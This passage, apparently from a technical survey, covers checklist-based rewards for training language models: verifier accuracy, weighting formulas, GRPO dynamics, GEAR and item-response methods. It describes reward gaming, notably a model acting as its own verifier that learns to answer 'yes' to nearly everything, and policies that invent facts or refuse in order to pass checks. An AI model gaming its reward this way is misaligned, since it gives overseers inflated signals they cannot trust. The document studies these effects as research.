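In RLCF, Viswanathan and colleagues had the 72B model score each response on one item at a time. Their prompt describes what scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 mean, and a critical error relevant to the question brings the score to 0. The prompt is somewhat inconsistent, since it opens with general criteria that include relevance and tone but ends by instructing the model to ignore everything the question doesn't imply. To reduce random variation, the researchers averaged 25 scores sampled at a high temperature.

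Language models are poor at exact counting, so for an item such as "Does the response contain the letter R at least three times?" a model also writes a short Python program. The prompt allows a program only when it can check the requirement perfectly, and recommends leaving 95% of cases to a reliable, inexpensive "human collaborator", which is actually the 72B model. The program's result counts as 0 or 100, and the item's final score is the average of that result and the 72B model's score.

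Because the program's and the model's scores are averaged, an item still earns 45 if the program correctly finds that a required word is missing but the model gives the response 90. But averaging also protects against bad programs. When a user wanted a greeting translated into Spanish, the program passed both a correct translation and a garbled string in several writing systems, while the model gave the translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

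Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the policy with each kind of grading alone. The table shows how often its responses met every constraint on FollowBench, by type of constraint. Content constraints are qualifiers that limit what counts as a valid answer.

| Grading in training | Average | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.4 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
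| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| Model only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Both | 75.3 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |

The case for exact checks is strong in principle, but these experiments support it only weakly. Grading with both programs and a model gave the best average, although the results behind that average are hard to explain. Adding programs helped most with content, which they can hardly check. The policy did better on format, where programs should help most, when only the model graded it. Some of these differences are probably noise. Programs also seem to have hurt when training started from the base model, which scored 51.7 on FollowBench with them and 55.3 without them.

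Grading took 92 hours on eight GPUs with 25 samples per item, 72 with ten, 40 with five and 32 with three. Using five samples instead of 25 saves more than half the time but makes the random error of the average about 2.2 times as large. Policies trained with fewer samples did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but they improved less consistently on FollowBench and got clearly worse on content and situation constraints. Three samples are about an eighth as many as 25 but take about a third as long, probably because the model reads the draft once and then produces many short answers. With long documents, reading would take up more of the time, so cutting the number of samples would save less.

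### Judging items together or separately

RLCF, Autorubric and Dash and colleagues' system use a separate call for each item. ACE-RL's verifier rates the whole checklist in one response, which takes less compute but makes each verdict depend on the text before it. The verifier may score the recommendation more leniently after rating the evidence from three towns highly. Researchers who study human raters call this the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the scores for others.

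Such spillover undermines one of the main advantages of a checklist, which is that averaging over several items reduces noise. Dash and colleagues show that if the errors on *K* yes/no items are independent, they add at most 1/(4*K*) to the variance of the average. For five items that is 0.05, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the average of five items can be as noisy as a single verdict. Judging each item in a separate call doesn't make the errors fully independent, because the same model reads the same draft each time.

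*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in essay scoring on two sets of essays. On the first set, the median model had a value of 0.19, and the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median model had 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. But under a different calibration, the same people's values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26, so the paper leaves open whether models show more or less halo than people.

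Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found that models judged items more accurately one at a time than as a whole checklist, and that explaining a verdict before giving it also helped. However, the way they built the benchmark favours judging items separately. They had four models judge whole checklists and kept only the items on which the models disagreed, so the test consists of items that had already caused trouble for whole-checklist judging. For the easier part of the benchmark, they then took as correct the verdicts on which the same models agreed when judging each item separately.

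*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on long reports. The study gave six models several items per call and compared their verdicts with human labels. For research reports, the changes in accuracy were small and went in both directions. For records of coding agents' work, which are about seven times as long, every model did worse with four or five items per call, often by more than ten points. ACE-RL's approach therefore looks reasonable for reports, although all six models were larger than its 8B verifier.

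Chen, Han and colleagues' survey reports that the order of the criteria can bias the scores. It also cites a study in which a judge that saw all the criteria and gave one overall verdict did better than item-by-item judges on tasks where completeness mattered. Splitting up the judgement made omissions harder to notice.

### What length adds

A verifier needs to find only one sentence to confirm that a report states the cost. Checking that every figure has a source is much harder, because the verifier has to find all the figures and a single unsourced one means the report fails the item. Suppose a report contains 40 properly sourced figures and the verifier has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each one as unsourced. If those errors are independent, the verifier will wrongly fail the report on this item about a third of the time.

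Contradictions are even harder to check because the evidence is in two passages. A report with forty figures has 780 pairs that could conflict, and the two figures that do may be in the summary and an appendix. A verifier that reads the report in sections could find each section consistent and miss the conflict. Other items, such as whether the conclusion follows from the body, don't depend on any particular passage.

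Peng and colleagues' benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 verdicts on research reports that average 7,100 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4% of items across the reports and coding records together, and then resolved their differences. The results below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met items that a model accepts and the share of unmet items that it rejects, so guessing scores 50.

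| Verifier | Facts | Logic | Numbers | Format | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.3 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.2 | 53.4 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 51.6 |

The best model matches the human reference score of 94.5, and even the 9B model does fairly well. But occasional errors add up across a checklist. If a verifier is right 88% of the time and its errors are independent, about half of drafts checked against five or six items will receive at least one wrong verdict.

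Ordinary checklists are also likely to be harder to apply than those of Peng and colleagues, who removed items that were ambiguous, needed missing information or combined several conditions. ACE-RL's checklists, for example, include combined items. None of the four categories isolates contradictions between distant passages. Accuracy was lower on the much longer coding records, with a best score of 89.4, but those records differ from reports in so many other ways that the gap can't be attributed to length.

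Asking the same model three to five times and taking the majority verdict captured most of the available gain, which was modest for reports. More votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Using different models should help more, because the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made on reports overlapped by only 16.1% on average. But if overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all the errors two models make, independent mistakes at these accuracies would overlap by only about 4%. So a panel of different models would remove many mistakes, but fewer than if the models made mistakes independently.

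### Training on imperfect verdicts

It's hard to tell how much wrong verdicts harm a policy if another fallible model judges the final result. Dash and colleagues avoided this problem by training on instructions for which programs can exactly check the real requirements, such as length limits and required keywords. They used the programs only to test the policy and the verifiers, not for training.

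The training set had 56,339 instructions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each one, usually with five to eight items, and an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 or 120 billion parameters answered each item once. The reward was the share of "yes" answers. After 500 steps of GRPO, the IFEval score of Cohere's Command R7B rose from 73.9 to 84.2 with the smaller verifier and to 85.0 with the larger one. Training on the exact checks raised it to 88.9, so training on the verifiers' imperfect answers achieved roughly 70% to 75% of the gain from exact checks.

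This result is surprisingly good given how often the verifiers were wrong. The 20B model accepted 87% of the items that a response met and 28% of those it failed, so meeting an item raised its average reward from 0.28 to 0.87. Such errors shrink the differences in average reward between drafts without reversing them, as long as they don't depend on some other feature of the draft that the policy can learn to exploit. When the same model judged whole responses, it accepted 48% of the fully correct ones and 34% of the others, which left a much smaller difference to learn from.

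Judging each item separately helped more when the verifier was weaker. With the 20B verifier, training on item verdicts gave a score of 84.2, compared with 80.8 for training on whole-response verdicts. With the 120B verifier, training on whole-response verdicts gave a slightly higher score, 85.6 compared with 85.0.

The researchers also calculated when item verdicts are guaranteed to bring the update closer to the one that exact all-or-nothing scoring would produce. Let *p′* and *q′* be the probabilities that the verifier correctly accepts a met item and rejects an unmet one, let *q* be the probability that it correctly rejects a whole response, and let Δ be the share of items that a failed response nevertheless meets. If errors are independent, it is sufficient that

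$$\left(1-q' + (p'+q'-1)\Delta\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1-q$$

With the 20B verifier's measured rates and five items, the condition holds for a response that meets two items but not for one that meets three. The guarantee therefore does not cover nearly complete responses, which are mostly what a well-trained policy writes. This matters less for long documents, because all-or-nothing scoring is seldom the right ideal for a report.

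In shorter runs of 200 steps, Dash and colleagues varied the checklist and the verifier separately:

| Source of the checklist | 20B verifier | 120B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true requirements | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Training with exact checks of the true requirements raised the score to 87.2. With the 20B verifier, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklist with the true requirements added 3.5 points, and then replacing the verifier's answers with exact ones added another 1.3. Improving the checklist therefore helped more than improving a verifier that was already this accurate. But a very weak verifier did not help, since training with the untrained policy as the verifier left the score at 73.8.

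The problem was worse when the same model served as both policy and verifier and was trained in both roles. It could then raise its reward by grading more leniently, and it learned to answer "yes" to almost everything. Its IFEval score fell to 55.1 by step 400. The fix combined training on correctly labelled verdicts, practice on the policy's recent drafts, several votes per item, and a penalty for "yes" votes on responses that had failed. With all four, the model reached 77.0 after 100 steps, which is a small gain for such a complicated method.

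All the instructions in these experiments have requirements that programs can check, and the test uses the same 25 types of requirement as the training data. A verifier's errors in judging whether an argument is persuasive could be less random and easier to exploit.

### What the verdicts cost

Judging cost only around $12 in Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric experiment, a small training run. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 321 instructions with an average of about 7.4 expert-written items each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each draft met each item. Each of the 50 training steps used 32 instructions and eight drafts per instruction, so the whole run needed about 95,000 verdicts, at about 13 cents per thousand.

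The size of the improvement is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the policy on 81 other instructions every five steps and reported the best result, from step 25, when the average score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795. By step 45 it had fallen to 0.629. Choosing a checkpoint and measuring its gain on the same 81 instructions exaggerates the gain. A rough calculation from their reported effect size suggests that the best of nine later checkpoints would score about 0.02 higher by luck even if training had done nothing. Every checkpoint from step 15 to step 35 beat the starting score, so some of the gain is probably real. When a second model graded new responses from the starting policy and the step 25 policy, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant.

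ACE-RL's settings require much more work. Each step produces 2,048 drafts (32 for each of 64 instructions), which need about 11,200 verdicts at an average of 5.48 items per checklist. Sampling 25 scores per item, as RLCF does, would require about 280,000 scores per step. With one verdict per item, all 200 steps would cost about $280 at Autorubric's price, and probably several times as much in practice because the drafts are longer.

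Most of a verifier's computation goes to reading. If drafts average 3,000 tokens, a verifier that judges the whole checklist in one call reads about 6 million tokens of drafts per step, while one that judges each item in a separate call reads about 34 million. The difference in computation can be much smaller if the calls share text. Dash and colleagues' prompt puts the question after the instruction and the draft, so all the calls for one draft begin with the same text, and a system can process that text once and reuse the result. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise report that separate calls multiply the cost by far less than the number of criteria.

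One study examines decision models as a cheaper alternative to language models. Decision models read a text and all its criteria in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any explanation. One of them, Jev, judged about 5,000 items for 6 cents in 29 seconds. Three inexpensive language models, judging one criterion at a time, cost 29 to 325 times as much for the same work but were significantly more accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons. When Jev assigned a high probability to a wrong answer, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending only Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model therefore saves money but adds little accuracy.

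Having Jev read every draft in a run like ACE-RL's would cost about $50, at its price of 4.2 cents per million tokens. However, Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev on student answers, learner essays and chatbot replies, so its accuracy on a 5,000-word report is unknown.

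## Weighting the items and combining them into one number

After the verifier judges every item, a program combines the verdicts into one reward. ACE-RL takes their unweighted mean. Other formulas can reverse the ranking of the two drafts of the council's report, or give both a reward of zero.

### Four formulas

Let $s_i$ be the verdict on item *i*, from 0 to 1, and let $w_i$ be the item's weight. The weighted mean is

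$$R_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The plain mean is the same formula with equal weights. The all-or-nothing score is 1 if every $s_i$ equals 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the council gives its five items weights that add up to 100, and leave length aside:

| | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from three towns | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| A reasoned recommendation | 30 | 0.5 | 1 |
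| Traders' objections | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| An opening summary | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Plain mean** | | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Weighted mean** | | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| **All-or-nothing** | | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted mean, draft A loses 15 points for its poorly supported recommendation and draft B loses 10 for omitting the cost, so draft B now scores higher.

For items that describe faults, a common formula uses negative weights and divides by the positive weights only:

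$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

A draft with every merit and no faults scores 1, and a bad enough draft scores below 0. If the council adds an item with a weight of −20 for naming individual traders who objected, and draft B names them, its score falls from 0.90 to 0.70. The council could instead give 20 points to drafts that avoid naming traders. The scores would then be 0.88 for draft A and 0.75 for draft B, instead of 0.85 and 0.70. GRPO would calculate the same advantages either way, because it standardises the rewards in each group, which cancels out adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by the same positive number. The choice between penalising a fault and rewarding its absence matters only if the developer raises negative scores to zero or averages the checklist reward with another one, such as a length reward.

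All-or-nothing scoring is the strictest option, and it wastes many drafts when the checklist is long. If a draft has an independent 80% chance of passing each of 20 items, only about 1.2% of drafts pass them all. About 91% of groups of eight drafts would then contain no successful draft, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies the all-or-nothing rule within groups of related items instead of to the whole list. It argues that when every item earns a fixed amount, a policy can satisfy the easy items instead of the one that matters. Under the grouped rule, completing part of a group earns almost nothing, and completing the last item earns the group's full weight. If the council grouped the recommendation with the cost, both drafts would lose all 40 points and tie at 0.60.

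### Where the weights come from

Experts can set the weights, but they don't always give the most weight to what matters most. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written checklists with their simulated panel's votes on which items were essential. In 10 of 48 checklists, the heavier items tended to be the ones that fewer panel members considered essential. A language model played the panel, so some of these disagreements may be its mistakes. The researchers also calculate the highest score a response can get if it fails one essential item and meets all the others. If the council considers the cost essential, a report that omits the cost can still score 0.90 under the council's weights.

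A model can also write the weights, as in RLCF, where they range from 0 to 100. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a model sort the items into four categories, then adds up the verdicts using a fixed weight for each category: 1 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall, or common mistake. Categories are easier to assign consistently than numbers, but they are crude because every essential item counts the same.

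The model also gives each item a numerical weight, but a response can fail an essential item and still score well in a weighted sum. In one of the paper's medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. An essential item with a weight of 5 requires a safe dose. The model's instructions describe a response that misses an essential item as invalid, but the positive weights add up to 22, so a response that fails only this item would still score 17/22, or 0.77.

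The same example shows that the sign of a weight has to match the item's wording. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that a response earns credit for avoiding them. But the pitfall in this example describes the fault itself, failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too quickly, and has a weight of −1. A program that gave 0.8 whenever the verifier marked this item as met would reward the omission.

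Penalties tend to carry little of the total weight. In the checklists that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines, 90.2% of the weight is on content or features that should be present and 8.6% is on things to avoid. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has the verifier raise the weights of the items that guard against faults. Violating one of these items should lower the score by at least as much as the draft could gain by adding material that satisfies more of the other items.

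If the results of past attempts are known, a developer can fit the weights to them. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) does this for coding agents, choosing weights so that checklist scores rank past attempts in the same order as their results. Reports have no such results, so a developer would need people to rank whole reports, and the fitted weights would reflect those people's preferences.

### Counting the same quality twice

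Checklist items often overlap in practice, although the survey by Chen, Han and colleagues defines them as mutually independent units. If two items always receive the same verdict, they act as a single item with their combined weight. The combined standard deviation of two equally weighted items across drafts is twice that of one item if they always agree, but 1.4 times if they vary independently.

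Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, looked for overlap between checklist items after adjusting for each draft's overall quality, since good drafts pass more items of every kind. Among pairs of items with the most similar wording, the share whose verdicts were still linked was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above chance, depending on the data set. Among the least similar pairs, it was within 0.7 points of chance. Comparing the wording is therefore a reasonable way to find duplicates, though it won't find all of them.

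Fixing the weight of each category before writing its items keeps the category from counting more when an item is split. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, does this for 129 criteria. If evidence is worth 40 points and its only item is split into four, each new item gets 10 points and evidence still counts for 40. When an item doesn't apply to a task, its points are divided among the others in its category.

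Fixed categories can still overlap. A report without evidence will probably fail both the evidence item and the item on a reasoned recommendation, so it loses points twice. If the council wants the second item to cover only the logic of the argument, this double penalty is a mistake and the item needs narrower wording.

### How much an item influences GRPO

In GRPO, an item's weight is only part of what determines its effect on the policy. Let $s_{ij}$ be the verdict on item *j* for draft *i*, $\bar{s}_j$ the average verdict on that item across the group, and *W* the sum of the weights. With a weighted mean, the gap between a draft's reward and the group's average is

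$$R_i - m = \frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j\,(s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j)$$

If every draft passes item *j*, then $s_{ij}$ and $\bar{s}_j$ are both 1, and if every draft fails it, both are 0. Either way, the item's term is zero for every draft. The item also adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't change the standard deviation. It therefore has no effect on the update, even with a weight of 40.

For a yes/no item that a share $p_j$ of the drafts pass, the standard deviation of its contribution is

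$$\frac{w_j}{W}\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

An item of a given weight has the most influence when half the drafts pass it. In a group of eight drafts, a 20-point item that four pass has slightly more influence than a 30-point item that only one fails.

Suppose all eight drafts of the council's report include the evidence, a reasoned recommendation and the objections, none states the cost, and four have an opening summary. Drafts with a summary get a reward of 0.90 and an advantage of +1, while those without one get 0.85 and −1. The summary determines the entire update even though it has the smallest weight, and changing that weight to 1 or 50 would make no difference. The council considers the cost twice as important, but it has no effect on the update because all eight drafts omit it.

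Unanimous verdicts like these are common. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52.3% to 80.5% of items received the same verdict for all eight drafts in a group, depending on the policy and the data set.

Several methods address this by adjusting the weights during training. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, keep the human weights for measuring the final result but, in training, give more weight to items on which the drafts currently differ. Their method, POW3R, beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, instead gives more weight to items that many drafts fail. *Focal Reward* (2026) does something similar, after finding that fixed weights only mildly improved results on the items with the most room for improvement.

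*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) standardises the verdicts on each item across the group of drafts before combining them. If only one draft in eight states the cost, it gets +2.65 on that item and the others get −0.38. A rare success therefore has a large effect, and a rare verifier error has an equally large one.

None of this reweighting helps if no draft states the cost, because the policy has no successful example to learn from. In such cases, Huang and colleagues steer half of the drafts towards the missing ability as the policy writes them. They then correct the update for this steering, since the policy would not have written those drafts unaided. They stop steering once the policy manages without it. The complete system raised scores on scientific questions by up to 7.43 points over the initial policy.

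### Adding up verdicts or asking for one score

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares two ways of using the same checklist. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks the response against each item separately, and a program takes the weighted mean of the results using the category weights. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the instruction, the response and the entire checklist, and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10, weighing the items itself. A program then converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1.

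Gunjal and colleagues built two data sets, one of 20,166 medical questions and one of 20,625 science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the checklists with access to a reference answer. The models were instructed to write 7 to 20 items per checklist and wrote 7.5 on average. The researchers then trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 responses per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

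The medical policies were tested on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench. Each science policy was tested four times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and the table gives the standard deviation over those four runs.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.082 | 0.303 ± 0.029 |
| Judge score alone | 0.249 | 0.341 ± 0.010 |
| Judge score with a reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 ± 0.035 |
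| Same general checklist for every question | 0.247 | 0.349 ± 0.037 |
| Explicit, o3-mini checklists | 0.256 | 0.333 ± 0.050 |
| Explicit, GPT-4o checklists | 0.298 | 0.303 ± 0.020 |
| Implicit, o3-mini checklists | 0.311 | 0.386 ± 0.041 |
| Implicit, GPT-4o checklists | 0.319 | 0.366 ± 0.019 |

Implicit aggregation did better than explicit aggregation in all four comparisons. On HealthBench, the best implicit result was 28% higher than the result from a judge score alone. The GPQA differences are less certain because results varied between runs and the number of questions was small. GPQA is also a multiple-choice exam, which is weak evidence of how well a policy writes.

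The ACE-RL experiments left open whether a checklist helps because of its content or because its items are scored one by one. On HealthBench, the content seems to have mattered more, since a judge that read the checklist and gave one score trained a better policy than separate verdicts did. Dash and colleagues found that separate verdicts helped with a weaker verifier, but their instructions had requirements that programs could check exactly, while medical advice leaves much more to the judge's discretion.

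Gunjal and colleagues conclude that letting the judge balance the items (implicit aggregation) works better than using fixed weights (explicit aggregation). But explicit aggregation also used yes/no verdicts and judged each item independently, so the weights may not explain the difference. Changing the model that wrote the checklists changed the explicit HealthBench result by 0.042 and the implicit one by only 0.009. A judge that reads the whole list may be able to compensate for badly chosen items or categories, which a program applying fixed weights can't do.

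In a further experiment, the full checklists gave a HealthBench score of 0.372. Removing the categories gave 0.376, removing the pitfalls gave 0.384, and keeping only the essential items gave 0.356. To explain the result for pitfalls, the researchers suggest that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes responses will make. These scores don't show that weights are unnecessary, because the experiment used implicit aggregation, where a judge can tell from the wording that a safe dose matters more than a tidy layout. A program that adds up verdicts can account for that difference only through the weights.

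Giving the checklist to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge also raised the policy's HealthBench score, from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the score rose by only 0.1 points.

Implicit aggregation brings back the drawbacks of a single judge score. The experiments also limited sequences to 3,584 tokens, so it is unclear whether a judge could weigh the items on a long checklist equally well while reading a 5,000-word report.

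### Items that depend on other items

A weighted sum gives credit for an item even when something it depends on is missing. Draft B earned all 30 points for its recommendation, although a recommendation to spend public money is hard to defend in a report that omits the cost. This problem can arise even if the verifier judges every item correctly, because the mistake is in how the program combines the verdicts. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a method called GEAR.

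Before training, GEAR uses a model to draw links between the items on each checklist. A link can be a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite or an activation condition, which determines whether another item applies at all. Each link has a retention factor λ, the share of the dependent item's score that survives if the prerequisite fails. The factors are 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for activation conditions. If item *i* depends on the items in the set *P(i)*, its adjusted score is

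$$\hat{s}_i = s_i \prod_{j \in P(i)} \left(\hat{s}_j + (1-\hat{s}_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

The program works through the items in order, adjusting every prerequisite before the items that depend on it, and then puts the adjusted scores into the formula for $R_{\text{norm}}$.

Suppose the cost is a strong prerequisite for the recommendation. Draft A states the cost, so its score stays at 0.85. Draft B doesn't, so it keeps only 6 of the 30 points for its recommendation and falls from 0.90 to 0.66, which puts Draft A ahead again. GEAR is designed to deduct points in two places for one omission, which is appropriate only if one item really depends on the other.

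Activation conditions are useful for penalties. A penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer, for example, should apply only if the response gives medical advice. The conditions work less well for items with positive weights, because the formula still includes those items' points in the denominator when they don't apply. If the council gives 10 points for stating how long a trial closure would last, a draft that recommends permanent closure can't earn those points, and its score is lower as a result.

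Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO and changed only how the program combined the verdicts. They compared GEAR with the ordinary normalised score and with hard gating, which removes all credit for an item when its prerequisite fails. The averages below cover HealthBench, WritingBench and a test of legal reasoning, with three training runs per method.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: WritingBench | Qwen2.5-7B: average | Llama 3.1 8B: WritingBench | Llama 3.1 8B: average |
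|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | 74.1 | 66.4 | 76.2 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 72.5 | 64.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 79.6 | 72.6 | 82.4 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the links, probably because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. GEAR still led when Lv and colleagues scored the policies with each benchmark's own method. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs where they had a preference.

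On HealthBench, random links between the items did slightly worse than no links, so GEAR doesn't work simply by lowering the scores of many items. Writing the conditions into the items themselves and using the normalised score gives much of the benefit without a new formula. This raised the average over both policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. For the council, such an item could be "The report states the cost and gives a reasoned recommendation that takes it into account".

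GEAR can also remove credit that a draft deserves. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept only about 65% of the credit for dependent items whose prerequisites were met, compared with 23% for hard gating. In a check of 180 links, 91.7% were valid, but the check couldn't measure how many links were missing. GEAR also cannot represent alternatives, such as a report that may use either a map or a table.

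### Items as test questions

Examiners have long known that two students can get the same mark by answering different questions. Item response theory, a branch of statistics for analysing tests, estimates a student's ability from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Yazdani and colleagues apply it to checklists, with drafts as the students and items as the questions. In their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the probability that draft *i* passes item *j* is

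$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the draft's overall quality, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A draft whose quality equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing the item. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. RRT assumes that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0, finds the value of $z_i$ that best fits the draft's verdicts, and uses it as the reward.

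In an example with five items, the difficulties are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, every discrimination is 1, and quality has a variance of 1. A draft that fails only the hardest item gets a quality estimate of 0.94, and a draft that fails only the easiest gets 0.60, although both have a plain mean of 0.80. The second estimate is lower because failing an item that nearly every decent draft passes is strong evidence of low quality. Among weak drafts that pass a single item, the one that passes the hardest gets −0.60 and the one that passes the easiest gets −0.94. The estimate depends most on the verdicts that fit a draft's general level least well.

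If RRT used the logistic curve, as many other models do, its ranking would depend only on the sum of the discriminations of the items passed, which is again a weighted sum. RRT is also an exception to the rule that unanimous items have no effect, because it doesn't simply add the verdicts. An item that every draft passes can change the distances between the drafts' estimates.

A small network predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from the instruction and the item's wording, and RRT updates it at every training step as the policy improves. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the verifier, RRT met 1.7 percentage points more of the items than GRPO with an ordinary weighted mean, averaged over four data sets, and 0.8 points more than POW3R. On a smaller Qwen model it was 0.2 points behind GRPO, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.1 points ahead. Each result comes from one training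 run, so the evidence that RRT trains better policies is weak. The difference in length was more consistent, with RRT's policies writing shorter responses in all 12 combinations of policy and data set.

RRT assumes that all the items measure one underlying quality, and that better drafts are always more likely to pass each of them. A council may want a report that is both complete and brief, but drafts that do better on one may do worse on the other. RRT also drops the developer's weights. An item that forbids naming individual traders may have little to do with the quality of the rest of the report, so its discrimination would be low and violating it would lower the score only slightly, even if the council cared strongly about it.

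The stronger argument for RRT may be that the verifier can judge fewer items. RRT's estimates can be used to find the unjudged items that would reveal most about the current drafts, generally those with high discrimination and a difficulty close to the drafts' quality. The system can judge those first and update its estimates after each one. Policies trained with half of the items judged scored within 0.1 points of policies trained using GRPO with every item judged. On the medical and science data, judging half of the items cut judging time by about 49% and the total time per training step by 23.5% to 28.7%.

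## Checking that a long document is true as well as complete

A checklist covers only what its author thought of before the policy wrote anything. It can require the council's report to state the cost of closing the street, but a report with an invented cost would meet that item. If the policy also makes up a traders' survey to support its recommendation, no item covers it. DR-Rubric researches the facts before writing its items, but even those items can check only the claims it predicted. To find the other errors, a verifier has to check the statements in the finished report.

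Coverage is the share of the required content that a document contains, and grounding is whether sources support its statements. Suppose the council supplies a folder of sources that deals with four of its five required points and contains nothing about cost. The policy writes three drafts:

| | Points covered | Claims made | Claims supported | Coverage | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
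| Inventive draft | 5 of 5 | 20 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Careful draft | 4 of 5 | 15 | 15 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| One-line draft | 0 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

If coverage is the only reward, the inventive draft scores highest, and the careful draft could match it by making up a cost. If grounding is the only reward, the one-line draft ties with the careful one. Each further claim then adds risk with no benefit, and a refusal always passes because it makes no claims. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of being entirely right, and one with 30 claims has only a 21% chance.

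In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found both effects when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions from memory. Their checklists contained facts that the model had stated in earlier samples and that Wikipedia confirmed. A second reward came from a small model that estimated whether each claim in the answer was true. Before this training, the model had a precision (the share of claims that were right) of 0.435 and a recall (a measure of how many correct facts it gave) of 0.661 on one test. Training on the checklist alone changed precision to 0.424 and recall to 0.678, while training on the truthfulness reward alone changed them to 0.724 and 0.369. Training on both rewards gave a precision of 0.552 and a recall of 0.681, both higher than before training.

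### Splitting a document into claims

The usual way to check a finished document is to have a model split it into short claims, search for evidence on each claim, and have a model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a version of this process called VeriScore as a reward. The original program took about two minutes per response, which they cut to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but they needed 32 GPUs for the checking alone.

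The way a sentence is split into claims also affects the score. In an example from *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a sentence describing Aaron Kwok as a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor is split into seven claims, six of which overlap. If the sentence were wrong about the acting, that one mistake would make at least three of the seven claims fail. Checking whole sentences avoids this repeated counting, but then a sentence with one wrong figure out of five counts the same as a sentence that is entirely false.

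Even a perfect check of every claim doesn't control which claims the policy makes. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' early models replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B show how this behavior depends on the reward. The relevance reward depends on whether a judge model rates the answer as better than a reference answer, and the win rate compares the trained model with the untrained one.

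| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
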